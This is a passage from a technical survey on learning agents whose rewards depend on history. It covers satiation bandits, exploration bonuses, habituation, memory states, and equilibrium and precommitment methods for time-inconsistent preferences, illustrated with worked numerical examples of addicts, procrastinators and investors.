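All of these models treat the arms as unrelated, although watching one thriller may make other thrillers less appealing. In 2023, Giulia Clerici and colleagues addressed this with a model called linear bandits with memory, which describes each action by a list of features and lets the last m actions change the reward from each feature. In the simplest case, if the learner took an action n times in the last m steps, the action's reward is multiplied by (1 + n)^p. With p = −1, one recent use halves the reward and two reduce it to a third. With a positive p, repetition raises the reward, so the model also covers habit. Clerici and colleagues' learner chooses among repeating cycles of actions, and its total regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(3/4). Halving the average regret per step therefore takes about 16 times as many steps.

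These guarantees depend on knowing the form of the history dependence. A learner designed for recharging bandits will keep making wrong predictions if the arms' rewards actually decline over several uses.

### Exploration bonuses

Designers of learning programs sometimes build in a taste for variety deliberately. In a maze with a single reward at the end, a program that explores at random may never find it, so designers add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. A common version is

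c/√N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s, including the present one, and c sets the size of the bonus. The fourth visit gives half as much as the first, and the hundredth gives a tenth. Another version gives 1 for the first visit to each state and nothing afterwards.

This kind of fatigue never wears off, unlike satiation in the bandit models, so the total bonus from n visits to a state doesn't depend on when they happen. If the agent can reach every state in one step and it doesn't discount, greedy choice is optimal, because the agent gains nothing by saving a state for later. In a maze, the agent has to travel between states, so it still needs to plan.

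*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) points out that such bonuses break the assumption of a fixed reward function, because the counts change with every step and the program usually can't observe them. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes two consequences. The program needs more data because its target keeps changing, and the stored values still include the bonus for reaching a new area after the area has stopped being new. The program may therefore keep returning to an area for a bonus it has already used up.

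Creus Castanyer and colleagues solve this by adding the counts to the state, which makes the bonus a fixed function of what the program observes. The rewards and the effects of actions stay the same, so the best policies for the enlarged problem are also the best for the original one. This works as long as the program can update the added numbers at each step without looking back at earlier steps, as it can with counts.

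The same method works for bonuses that don't use exact counts. A program that takes images as input rarely sees the same one twice, so one alternative summarizes each image as a short list of numbers ψ and gives the bonus ψᵀC⁻¹ψ. The matrix C accumulates the summaries of everything the program has seen, so familiar images get a smaller bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues add C to the state. Another bonus is −log p(s), where p(s) is the program's current estimate of how often it visits s. If that estimate is a normal distribution, adding its mean and variance to the state is enough.

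The disadvantage is a much larger state. With ten rooms and up to 20 visits to each, there are over 16 trillion combinations of counts, far too many to store a value for each. Creus Castanyer and colleagues use neural networks instead, hypothesizing that networks generalize across many states better than they track a changing reward. They report that their method improved all three types of bonus in tasks including mazes and 3D navigation, and outperformed earlier methods of stabilizing the bonuses.

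A stable bonus can still reward the wrong behaviour. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. In inspection mode, the agent learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display then stays off. In play mode, the display keeps showing random digits and colours, which follow a rule the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes.

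A count-based bonus favours play, because after inspection the agent sees almost nothing but the same blank observation. Over 1,000 steps, the total bonus is a little over 60 with inspection and can exceed 110 with play. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the bonus runs for 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes it skips the inspection, so the agent sees varied observations but misses the one fact it could have learned. Over an infinite horizon, every policy has an infinite total bonus and a long-run average of zero, so the bonus doesn't favour either mode.

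### Learners that habituate and compare

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether it could help a program to get used to its rewards. They trained Q-learning agents on the reward

w₁r + w₂(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃(r − ρ)

where r is the reward from the task itself. The second term represents habituation, because it shrinks as the agent comes to expect the reward. The third compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The researchers tested 1,330 combinations of weights and judged each by how much task reward the agent collected, regardless of how much of the modified reward it got.

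The agents moved through a grid of rooms where food was worth 1 and poison −1. In the simplest task, an agent that found the food could stay there. In another, the food moved every 1,250 steps. In the other two, reaching the food sent the agent to a random place, so it had to keep finding its way back. The table gives the average task reward over 100 environments for the best agent of each type.

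| Task | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Small grid, agent moves after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Small grid, food moves | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |
| Large grid, agent moves after eating | below 103 | below 103 | 103 | 130 |

Comparison helps because it makes the agent explore. Every empty square falls short of the aspiration level, so the agent gives it a negative value and moves on to squares it hasn't visited, whose values are still zero. Habituation alone helped a great deal when the food moved, but it made no clear difference when the food stayed in place, since the results varied widely between environments.

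The stored values explain this. With δ = 0.99, an ordinary agent, which gets only the task reward, comes to value staying at the food at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. For a habituated agent, with habituation alone and w₂ = 1, the value levels off at about 0.99. If the food then disappears and the learning rate is 0.1, each further step at the empty square lowers the ordinary agent's stored value by 0.1 per cent and the habituated agent's by about 10 per cent. The ordinary agent therefore takes 693 steps to halve its stored value, while the habituated agent takes 7.

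In the large grid, comparison on its own led to a strange aversion, which Dubey and colleagues studied in a simpler version where eating always sent the agent back to the start. The agent passed through the starting squares so often that their values kept falling, and it began to avoid the food that would return it to them. From the square next to the food, it took three steps to reach the food instead of one. Habituation reduced this aversion because getting zero reward is a positive surprise for an agent that expects a negative one.

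These gains are large partly because the ordinary agents explored only at random and the researchers chose the best weights and aspiration level for each kind of environment. They also tested agents on ten-armed bandits against a standard method that gives a bonus to rarely tried arms. With fixed rewards, that method earned 4,876, compared with 4,649 for an agent with a fixed aspiration level and 4,384 for an ordinary one. When all ten arms were nearly equally good, comparison brought no benefit and the agent was dissatisfied throughout. So habituation and comparison can make a simple learner more effective, but the experiments don't show that they are the best way to do it.

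### Which histories a learner can forget

Last night's dish, the satiation levels and the visit counts are all memory states. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed "reward machines" for rewards that depend on a sequence of events, such as fetching the coffee before going to the office. A reward machine is a small diagram of the stages of a task, and the current stage serves as the memory state. But in each case, the designer has to know which parts of the past matter.

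Haskell derives the memory state from the agent's preferences instead. The method starts with the full history and merges any two histories of the same length that meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- Every plan for the future is worth the same after one as after the other.
- If the agent takes the same action after both and the same state follows, the two longer histories can also be merged.

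The last condition is necessary because two histories can lead to the same total reward at different times. Suppose two days remain, with no discounting. Whatever the agent does, it will receive 1 today and 0 tomorrow after one history, and 0 today and 1 tomorrow after another. Every plan is worth 1 today in both cases, but tomorrow the remaining value will be 0 after the first history and 1 after the second. A program that had merged the two histories could not assign the correct value to each.

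Two histories may also need different memory states even if the agent ranks its plans in the same way after both. For example, a smoker's cough may make every future day worse by the same amount without changing how the smoker ranks the remaining plans. The memory state still has to include the cough, because otherwise the smoker couldn't take it into account when deciding whether to smoke in the first place.

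In one of Haskell's examples, the reward is u(x − z), where x is consumption and z is a habit stock that becomes qz + (1 − q)x after each step. Let q = 0.8 and start from a stock of zero. Someone who smokes ten cigarettes on Monday and none on Tuesday ends Tuesday with a stock of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Someone who smokes none on Monday and eight on Tuesday also ends with 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the two smoke the same amounts from Wednesday on, their stocks stay equal and they get the same rewards. Histories that lead to the same stock can therefore be merged. If more consumption always raises the reward, histories with different stocks must stay separate while any choices remain, so the stock is all the agent needs to remember about its past.

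The diner's histories merge much further, from 1,024 possible histories of ten dinners to two, because only the last dish affects future rewards.

Haskell proves that no memory state can merge more histories than this one and still allow the agent to evaluate plans one step at a time. In outline, suppose another memory state gives two histories the same summary. If that summary includes the physical state, determines the value of every plan and can be updated from one step to the next, the two histories meet all three conditions, so Haskell's method has already merged them. The smallest memory state can still be large, and if every detail of the past matters, it is the full history.

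### Planning with the merged state

With the habit stock in the state, the agent can plan backwards from the final step. The best value it can obtain from date t onwards satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of each state in terms of the states that may follow it:

J_t(s, z) = max over x of [u(x − z) + δE J_{t+1}(s′, qz + (1 − q)x)]

Here s is the physical state, and E is the average over the possible next states s′.

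In the habit example with two actions, A gives 1 plus its share of past choices, s, and B gives 1.2 plus its own share, 1 − s. With one step left, the agent takes A if s is above 0.60. With two steps left and no discounting, taking A twice gives 2.2 + 1.8s and taking B twice gives 4.4 − 1.8s, so the threshold rises to about 0.61. An agent with s = 0.605 would therefore take A with one step left but B with two. The agent only needs to store s, whichever history produced it.

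Haskell proves that the resulting policy is as good as any policy that uses the full history, provided the available actions depend only on the merged state. Two smokers with the same habit stock may have different amounts of money. If money limits what they can buy, the state has to include it, even if it doesn't affect their tastes. Haskell also assumes that the range of available actions changes smoothly with the state. Finally, the theorem assumes a final date, so it doesn't cover the earlier examples in which agents act forever.

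### Separating beliefs from tastes

A person's history can change what they expect as well as what they enjoy. If a smoker buys more cigarettes this year than last, the habit may have grown, or the smoker may now think smoking is less dangerous. The difference matters because abandoning a plan after learning something new is not time-inconsistent.

Haskell shows when one can divide the memory state into a belief part and a taste part. The belief part contains everything that affects how the agent evaluates an uncertain future, including its attitude to risk. The taste part contains everything that affects how it values present consumption and weighs it against the future. In one example, an investor has a habit stock and a level of optimism. The habit stock rises with consumption and affects only the reward, while optimism falls after a market crash and affects only the probability the investor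 assigns to another crash.

The division works only if memory can be separated from the physical state and every difference in memory appears in at least one of the two parts. Even then, the same number may be in both. In another of Haskell's examples, an anxious person expects disaster with probability m and also suffers directly from the anxiety, by an amount proportional to m². Their behaviour may not reveal whether they are pessimistic or just find anxiety unpleasant.

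### What a larger state can't repair

Haskell derives all of this from a set of axioms that includes dynamic consistency, so the theory compresses preferences that are already consistent and can't make inconsistent ones consistent. The potential addict with current-reward evaluation violates dynamic consistency even if the state contains the full history, so adding more memory can't fix the inconsistency.

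A programmer could still put "has tried the drug" into the state and train an ordinary Q-learning program on it. The program would receive each reward when it took the action, so it would use real-time-reward evaluation and learn to try the drug and keep taking it. This training would remove the conflict only by replacing the addict's original objective with a different one.

More memory doesn't remove present bias either, because the naive agent that keeps putting off its switch to B already knows its share of past choices exactly.

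## Planning around one's later choices

An agent that foresees a conflict between its present and later preferences can plan around it without changing those preferences. It can bind its later selves to today's plan, or it can predict what they will choose and choose the best current action given those predictions.

### Binding later selves

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes a recovering alcoholic who knows they become short-sighted in the evenings, so they pour their alcohol away in the morning. This works only if they act before their preference changes and can't easily undo it in the evening. If there is a shop next door, pouring the alcohol away may only cost them the price of a new bottle.

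The device also has to be strong enough to change the later choice. After trying the drug, the potential addict values continuing at 1 and quitting at −2, so a fine for continuing must be more than 3. A fine of 4 costs the agent nothing, because the agent quits and never pays it. If the fine were only 2, an agent that tried the drug would continue and pay the fine.

Binding can leave the agent worse off if circumstances change. Suppose that, with probability p, the agent falls ill after trying the drug and the drug becomes a useful medicine, so that continuing is worth 4 by either set of tastes. A device that prevents continuing gives the agent 2 in total, by its initial tastes. Without the device, an agent that tries the drug always continues, for an average of 2 + 4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 1. Binding is therefore better only if the chance of illness is below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. A device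 with an exception for illness would give 2 + 4p, which is better than either. But someone else would have to judge whether the agent was ill, because the later self has a reason to claim that it is.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, argue that precommitment does badly over long periods in a random environment because events may differ from what the agent expected. This is a good objection to crude commitment devices and mistaken forecasts, but it is weaker against a plan that names an action for every contingency and gets the probabilities right, since no random event can make such a plan a mistake by the first self's standards.

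If the selves disagree only about discounting or tastes, the agent can easily find the best plan to bind itself to by keeping the first self's weights and tastes for every date and solving the problem in the ordinary way. An objective that penalizes variance, like the investor's, is harder because the value of a choice after heads depends on what would have happened after tails. Lesmana and Pun note that special methods exist for some of these objectives, but that the general alternative, listing every possible course of events, quickly becomes unmanageable.

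### Solving backwards

An agent without a way to bind its later choices can treat its self at each date as a separate player in a game. It then looks for an equilibrium, a plan that no single self would want to depart from if the others follow it. The equilibrium is called subgame-perfect if this condition holds after every history, including histories the plan would never produce.

If there is a last date, the agent can find such a plan by backward induction:

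1. For every history that could lead to the last date, find the action that the last self would choose.
2. Move back one date. For each history and each action, work out which rewards will follow, given the later choices already found.
3. Value those rewards as the self at that date would, and record its best action.
4. Repeat until the first date.

An ordinary planner also works backwards, but it only has to carry back one number, the value of the best continuation. An agent with time-inconsistent preferences has to carry back the rewards themselves, because each earlier self may value them differently.

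Lattimore and Hutter give a three-step example. Self 1 puts weights of 2, 1 and 2 on the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3, while self 2 puts weights of 3 and 1 on the rewards at steps 2 and 3.

| Plan | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Go on, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Self 1 would most like to continue and then wait. But self 2 would take the quick reward, which would leave self 1 with 5. Self 1 therefore stops at once and gets 8. A naive agent would continue and end up with 5. With a binding device, self 1 could get 9.

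If the quick reward is reduced from 3 to 1, self 2 would rather wait, so self 1 goes on. The quick reward affects self 1's choice even though the agent doesn't take it in either case. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that no single set of discount weights can reproduce equilibrium behaviour in general. Such weights would have to rank 4, 0, 0 above 1, 1, 3 in one case and below it in the other. An observer who saw the agent stop would therefore be wrong to conclude that it preferred 4 now to 1, 1, 3.

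### When there is no last date

If the agent acts forever, there is no last step from which to start backward induction. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium plan still exists if the numbers of actions and observations are finite, rewards are bounded, and the value of the distant future shrinks towards zero. They cut the problem off at a date T, solve it backwards, and repeat this for later and later T. Some sequence of these solutions converges, meaning that its choices at any given date eventually stop changing. The limiting plan is an equilibrium because what happens after a very late cut-off hardly matters to any earlier self.

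There may be more than one solution. For example, the earlier agent counts only the present step and the next one, and can collect a single reward that grows from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. If the problem ends at step T, the last self collects. The self before it waits, because it also counts the larger reward at T. The self before that collects, because the next self would wait and this self counts nothing after that. The choices alternate like this back to step 1, so the agent collects 1/2 at step 1 if T is odd and 2/3 at step 2 if T is even. If there is no last step, both plans are equilibria. Either is better than waiting forever, as the naive agent does.

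Habits can also produce several equilibria. The agent settled on action A, with δ = 0.97 and β = 0.7, valued switching to B immediately at 1.30. It values a switch one to five steps away at 1.50, 1.45, 1.41, 1.36 and 1.32, but a switch six steps away at only 1.28, so it is willing to wait at most five steps. One equilibrium plan is to switch at step 1 or, if the agent fails to switch then, at step 7, step 13 and so on. At step 1, waiting would mean a delay of six steps, so the agent switches. Moving all the dates one step later gives another equilibrium, and there are six in all. Foresight limits the delay to at most five steps, whereas the naive agent never switches.

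Lattimore and Hutter say that surprisingly little work has been done on how the selves would settle on one equilibrium. They see this as another reason to give agents time-consistent discount weights. That advice is useful to someone designing a program, but it doesn't help a smoker, who can't choose their own discount weights.

### How much a small disagreement can cost

A designer who wants an agent to keep to its plans can use discounting schemes other than exponential discounting. Under what Lattimore and Hutter call power discounting, a reward at age t has a weight such as 1/t². At age 20, a reward ten years away counts for 44 per cent as much as one today. At age 60, it counts for 73 per cent. The agent becomes more patient as it ages but never changes its plan, because the weight for each age is fixed.

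Any other departure from the original weights can cause a reversal somewhere. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter take two dates whose relative weight has changed and construct a choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, with the ratio of the smaller to the larger lying between the old and new relative weights. For the hyperbolic discounter in the money case, the weight of day 31 relative to day 30 falls from 97 to 50 per cent by the time day 30 arrives. If offered 0.73 on day 30 or 1 on day 31, it will plan to wait but then take the 0.73.

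Small disagreements have small costs, however. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and let Δ_k be the total difference between the weights of self k and self k + 1, added up over the dates that both still face. If every self follows its own best plan, the loss by self 1's weights is at most

ε + Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_{t−1}

where t is a date after which self 1 expects no more than ε of value, whatever the agent does. (Multiplying all of one self's weights by a constant doesn't affect its choices, so one can first rescale them to match the original weights as closely as possible.)

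This is because self 1 chooses the first action and then hands over to self 2. The two selves can disagree by at most Δ_1 about how much better self 1's plan is than what actually follows, because no reward differs by more than 1 between them. Self 1's loss is therefore at most Δ_1 plus self 2's loss, self 2's loss is at most Δ_2 plus self 3's, and so on.

The bound is useful for programs that look a fixed number of steps ahead. Each new step adds only one more date for the program to consider, and with δ = 0.9 that date has little weight if the program looks far enough. For a program that looks 50 steps ahead, the bound is about 0.05, when the most it could earn is about 9. For one that looks 10 steps ahead, the bound is about 2 out of 6, which guarantees little. Lattimore and Hutter also construct cases in which the loss comes very close to the bound, so no general bound could be much tighter.

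Because these theorems allow history-dependent rewards, they apply to a smoker with present bias and a growing habit. But they assume all selves agree on what each reward is and disagree only about its weight, so they don't cover current-reward evaluation.

The reasoning behind the bound extends to that case. At a handover, the agent then loses at most the change in the reward from the plan it abandons plus the change in the reward from the plan it adopts. For the potential addict, the drug changes the reward from quitting by 2 and the reward from continuing by 4, so the bound is 6. Judged by its initial tastes, the agent loses 3 when it continues instead of quitting.

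### Teaching a program to find an equilibrium

Backward induction requires the agent to know how its actions affect its rewards. Lesmana and Pun adapt reinforcement learning to find equilibrium plans when the agent has to learn this.

The ordinary Bellman update adds the present reward to the value of the best continuation, as the next self sees it. This is correct only if the present self agrees with that value, apart from the usual discount. Lesmana and Pun therefore subtract the disagreement:

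value now = present reward + next self's value − (next self's value of what follows − present self's value of what follows)

The two terms for the next self cancel on average. What remains is the present self's own valuation of choices that it doesn't control.

The three-step addict with β = 0.6 gets 2 from trying the drug. Its next self will then continue using, which the next self values at −1.4 and the first self values at −1.8. The uncorrected update uses the next self's value, so it gives 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 for trying the drug. Subtracting the 0.4 difference between the two values corrects this to 0.2, which is still more than the 0 from abstaining. The addict therefore tries the drug, knowing that it won't quit. If it could bind itself to quit, it would get 0.8.

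The investor from the coin example needs a different correction. Its scores after the toss average 5, but before the toss it also dislikes the spread between heads and tails. Subtracting the penalty of 5 for that spread gives the correct score of 0.

To make these corrections, the program has to store how each earlier self would value each later reward. With 10 dates, 20 states and 2 actions, ordinary finite-horizon Q-learning stores 400 values. If the reward can also depend on the date and state from which the agent judges it, the extra tables may need up to 176,000 entries.

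Lesmana and Pun also change the order in which the program improves its plan. A standard method called policy iteration evaluates the current plan, improves the action in each state and repeats. In a consistent problem, each round produces a plan at least as good as the last, but this guarantee fails when the selves disagree. In their backward policy iteration, the program starts from the last date and updates each self's choice against the choices it has just found for later selves. It changes an action only if the new one is strictly better. Otherwise, a later self might keep switching between two actions it values equally, and earlier selves that do care which one it takes would have to keep readjusting.

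With finitely many states and actions, this process provably stops, and the resulting plan is an equilibrium. If the program compares every action at each date, it needs only two rounds, one to find the plan and one to confirm it. In large problems the program can't check everything, so other versions learn from sampled experience. One of these adjusts actions gradually and may find only a local equilibrium.

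The gradual version was tested on a simulated investor who divides wealth between a risky and a safe asset and cares about the mean and variance of final wealth. The program was given the correct mathematical form of the values, so it had to learn only the risky asset's average return and volatility. The example shows how to apply the method, but its problem is much easier than finding an equilibrium whose form is unknown.

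They list habit formation among the sources of time inconsistency, but their test contains no habits. Habit formation causes time inconsistency only when one of the conditions for consistency fails. Their framework allows for current-reward evaluation, because the reward may depend on the state of the self judging it. If the state records whether the potential addict has tried the drug, the program can assign continuing a value of −3 when the first self judges it and 1 when the second does.

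Others have built learners with hyperbolic discounting without looking for an equilibrium. One method uses the fact that the average of δ^t over all values of δ between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + t). A program can therefore train many exponential learners with different discount factors and average their values. Lesmana and Pun cite 2019 work by William Fedus and colleagues, in which a hyperbolic agent of this type outperformed an exponential one in several domains, but they point out that nobody has established in what sense the resulting policy is optimal. If each learner's values are calculated as though it will control all later choices, the average combines the values of futures that can't all happen. A higher game score wouldn't show that the policy is optimal, since it may only mean that training on many time horizons helps the program learn.

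### Methods from 2026

*Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* (Huang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that act continuously and choose partly at random. The agent gets a bonus for randomness, scaled by λ. In equilibrium, it favours better actions but doesn't always take the best one. If an action is better than another by 0.3, the agent is about 20 times as likely to choose it when λ = 0.1, but only 1.35 times as likely when λ = 1.

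Because the plans needn't improve from one round to the next, Huang and colleagues instead prove that successive rounds change the values by less and less. The values approach a limit at an exponential rate, and this limit gives an equilibrium. They also prove that the equations for this equilibrium have only one smooth solution, so under their assumptions the method avoids having to choose between several smooth equilibria.

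The reward in their model can depend on the state of the self that judges it, which allows for changing tastes. But they assume that random noise affects every part of the state, and a habit stock normally has no noise of its own. Once the smoker has chosen how many cigarettes to smoke, the formula fixes tomorrow's stock exactly. The theorem would therefore apply directly only to a habit that also fluctuated at random. The proof also requires that the end date be fixed and that actions affect the direction in which the state moves but not the amount of noise.

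Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, avoid the randomness bonus because it changes the problem the agent is solving. Their program alternates between two steps. In the first, it holds its predictions about later selves fixed, uses them to adjust the reward so that the problem becomes an ordinary time-consistent one, and improves its policy for that problem. In the second, it recalculates the predictions for the new policy. When the policy and the predictions agree, the program has found an equilibrium. Guo and colleagues prove that the second step converges, but not that the whole procedure does.

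They tested the method on two financial problems. In the first, an investor cared about mean and variance, and after 10,000 training episodes the learned policy was close to the exact solution. The method also learned faster and more accurately than one that used random policies. In the second, an investor with non-exponential discounting tried to track a target, and the learned policy was also close to the known solution. But the learned policies varied noticeably more between training runs than those of a comparable investor with exponential discounting, so the equilibrium seems to be harder to learn reliably. In both tests, the researchers built knowledge of the solution's form into the program. Neither test involved habits or satiation.

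### A plan that every self would reject

All of these methods look for a plan that no self would abandon if the others kept to it. Such a plan may still be worse for every self than another plan they could have followed together.

Suppose an agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 can drink on two nights. Each drink is worth 1 that night and reduces the next day's reward by 1.5. On either night, the current self values a drink at 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.1, whatever the other self does. The only equilibrium is therefore to drink on both nights.

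| Plan | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink on both nights | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Abstain on both nights | 0 | 0 |
| Drink on the first night only | 0.1 | −1.5 |
| Drink on the second night only | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Both selves, and the self that wakes up with a hangover on the third day, would prefer abstaining on both nights to the equilibrium. Precommitment wouldn't lead them to abstain on both nights either, because if self 1 could bind self 2, it would drink tonight and prevent self 2 from drinking tomorrow. That is even worse for self 2 than the equilibrium.

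Lattimore and Hutter's example of the growing reward contains a milder version of the problem. In the equilibrium that collects the reward at step 1, self 1 gets 1/2 and self 2 gets nothing. In the one that collects it at step 2, both get 2/3. Later selves get nothing in either. The first plan is worse, but it is still an equilibrium. Self 1 can wait and hope that self 2 follows the better plan, while the two drinkers have no better equilibrium to choose.

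The objection is therefore right that an equilibrium isn't necessarily the best an agent could do. Lattimore and Hutter themselves say it isn't always clear that an agent should follow one. An equilibrium is more convincing as a prediction of what sophisticated selves will do when they can't bind one another and each decides alone.

The drinkers can do better if there is no last night. Let δ = 0.95, and suppose every self follows the rule "abstain, unless an earlier self has drunk, in which case drink". A first drink gives 1 tonight but leads to a reward of −0.5 on every later day, for a total of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 19 = −4.7. No self wants to be the first to drink, so abstaining forever is an equilibrium. Drinking every night is also an equilibrium, because a self that expects the others to drink whatever it does gains about 0.15 by drinking too.

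The better plan depends on the threat that one lapse will lead to drinking forever. That threat is fragile because, after a lapse, every later self would rather forgive it and start abstaining again. If the first self expects to be forgiven, lapsing is worthwhile.

To keep the better plan stable, the agent also has to remember a lapse long after it has stopped affecting any reward. Last night's drink is the only part of the past that affects today's reward, so the smallest memory state in Haskell's sense would discard any earlier lapse. But a rule based only on last night can't keep the agent sober, because a self that was supposed to drink as punishment could abstain once instead, and the next self would see a clean record.

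## Using the past to keep a plan consistent

To stay sober, the drinkers had to remember lapses that no longer affected any reward. Memory can also help an agent that has several objectives, even if none of them depends on the past.

The agent in Pitis's Procrastinator's Peril, for example, values play at 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. It never starts working, because every morning it plans to play for one more day and then start working. Its state on the second day is the same as on the first and doesn't record that it has already taken a day off.

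### Why no fixed reward works

Pitis's impossibility theorem shows that no Markovian reward can consistently represent the preferences of an agent with several objectives whose discount factors can differ. The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are dynamically consistent and satisfy the expected-utility axioms (so it ranks uncertain prospects by their average value), that it is indifferent between prospects that are equally good on every objective, and that every objective has some influence on its preferences.

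The premise about indifference is deliberately weak. It doesn't require the agent to prefer a plan that scores higher on every objective, so an agent that serves a group of people could give negative weight to a malicious member's wishes.

The premises about expected utility and indifference imply, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, that the agent's value for any plan is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. Dynamic consistency requires that this value also equal a reward plus a discount factor times the value of the rest of the plan. These requirements conflict, which we can see by comparing three plans that start tomorrow.

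| Plan from tomorrow | Value of play | Value of work |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one day, then always play | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 |
| Always work with probability 0.1, otherwise always play | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The top two plans are equally good for play, so the difference of 2.40 between them comes from work. Seen from today, that difference is 0.9 × 2.40 = 2.16, so the agent's overall discount factor would have to be 0.9. The top and bottom plans are equally good for work, so the difference of 0.40 between them comes from play. Seen from today, that difference is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, so the overall discount factor would have to be 0.5. No single overall discount factor therefore fits both comparisons.

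If all the objectives had the same discount factor, this conflict would disappear. Pitis therefore asks whether there is an objectively correct discount factor that every objective should use, but leaves the question open.

The proof also assumes that play and work have the same weights tomorrow as today. This follows if the agent's preferences depend only on its present state, since the state hasn't changed.

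### Weights that change with the history

Pitis gives up that assumption and keeps the four premises. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Weighted reward from playing | Weighted reward from working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
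| 4 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The agent now plays on day 1 and works from day 2 on. On day 2, working forever is worth 2.70, while playing one more day first is worth 2.68. The difference is 0.02, as it was on day 1, when these two plans were worth 3.20 and 3.18. The agent keeps to the plan it made on day 1 because each later self uses the weights that the first self gave to the remaining days.

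A program can do this by adding one number per objective to its state. Each number y starts at 1, and after each step the program updates it by

y_i ← y_i δ_i/δ_Σ

where δ_i is the objective's discount factor and δ_Σ is the agent's overall one. Play and work need only two numbers between them, however long the history becomes.

δ_Σ doesn't affect the agent's choices here, because they depend only on the ratio between the weights. The table above uses δ_Σ = 1. With δ_Σ = 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.56 on day 2. δ_Σ would matter for comparing prospects that follow different histories. Pitis treats its correct value as an open normative question, and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

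The weights in Pitis's scheme depend on past actions only if the discount factors depend on what the agent does. Pitis says that the agent has to keep track of past play, but when the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many days have passed. An agent that worked by accident on day 1 would have the same weights on day 2 as if it had followed its plan, so it would work again and never take its day off. Strotz had already shown that tying the weights to calendar dates in this way never causes a change of plan.

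He and Zhou describe other research with the same aim, in which researchers start from an agent's initial preferences and look for later preferences that keep the first plan optimal.

### The case for ignoring what might have been

Pitis's agent still satisfies the expected-utility axioms. The older dispute in decision theory is about agents that don't, such as the investor who dislikes variance. Before the coin toss, the investor plans to take $6 if the coin lands heads, but when it does, the investor takes $10.

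Hammond, who described the potential addict, also made the best-known case against such preferences. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) argued that only what can still happen should count. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) restated the case in terms of regret over mistakes that one could have foreseen, rather than over bad luck. His example, from the statistician Leonard Savage, is a man who adds a $93.85 radio to a new car because the amount seems small next to the price of the car, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car.

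In Hammond's theory, an agent that reaches a choice faces a new decision problem that starts there, and it may revise its earlier plan. Hammond asks which preferences could explain the agent's behaviour in every possible decision problem, both at the beginning and at each later point. He proves that they must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy the independence axiom and a similar principle for events without known probabilities. Under independence, an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z with the same probabilities.

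The investor shows how the argument works:

1. After heads, only $10 and $6 are available, so the investor takes $10.
2. Before the toss, its behaviour therefore amounts to choosing an even chance of $10 or nothing.
3. But its preferences before the toss rank an even chance of $6 or nothing higher, and this was available too.

No single set of preferences explains both the choice after heads and the result as seen before the toss. One can build a similar problem for any preferences that violate independence.

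Hammond's principle allows for habits and satiation, because last night's pizza affects how much the diner will enjoy tonight's, and tonight's enjoyment is still to come. It also allows for Pitis's procrastinator, because an outcome in Hammond's theory can be a whole sequence of days of work and play. It does exclude giving weight to what would have happened on tails after the coin has landed heads.

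The weakest premise is that choosing between $10 and $6 after heads is the same as choosing between them with no toss at all. One defence is to include any relevant part of the past in the description of the outcome, such as "$10 after a toss that could have paid nothing". But Hammond's theorem also assumes that any outcome can appear in any decision problem. This one can't appear in a problem without a toss, so the defence weakens the theorem.

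### Risks that the agent has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the premise. In his view, a risk that an agent has already borne is still relevant to its later choices. After heads, the investor should still judge each choice as part of the whole gamble. Judged this way, taking $10 scores 0 and taking $6 scores 1.2, so the investor takes $6 as planned. To do this, the investor has to remember both what happened and what it would have received after tails.

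Machina's best-known example is a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss, but her son argues that she should toss again because she prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat. She can reasonably reply that he has had his chance.

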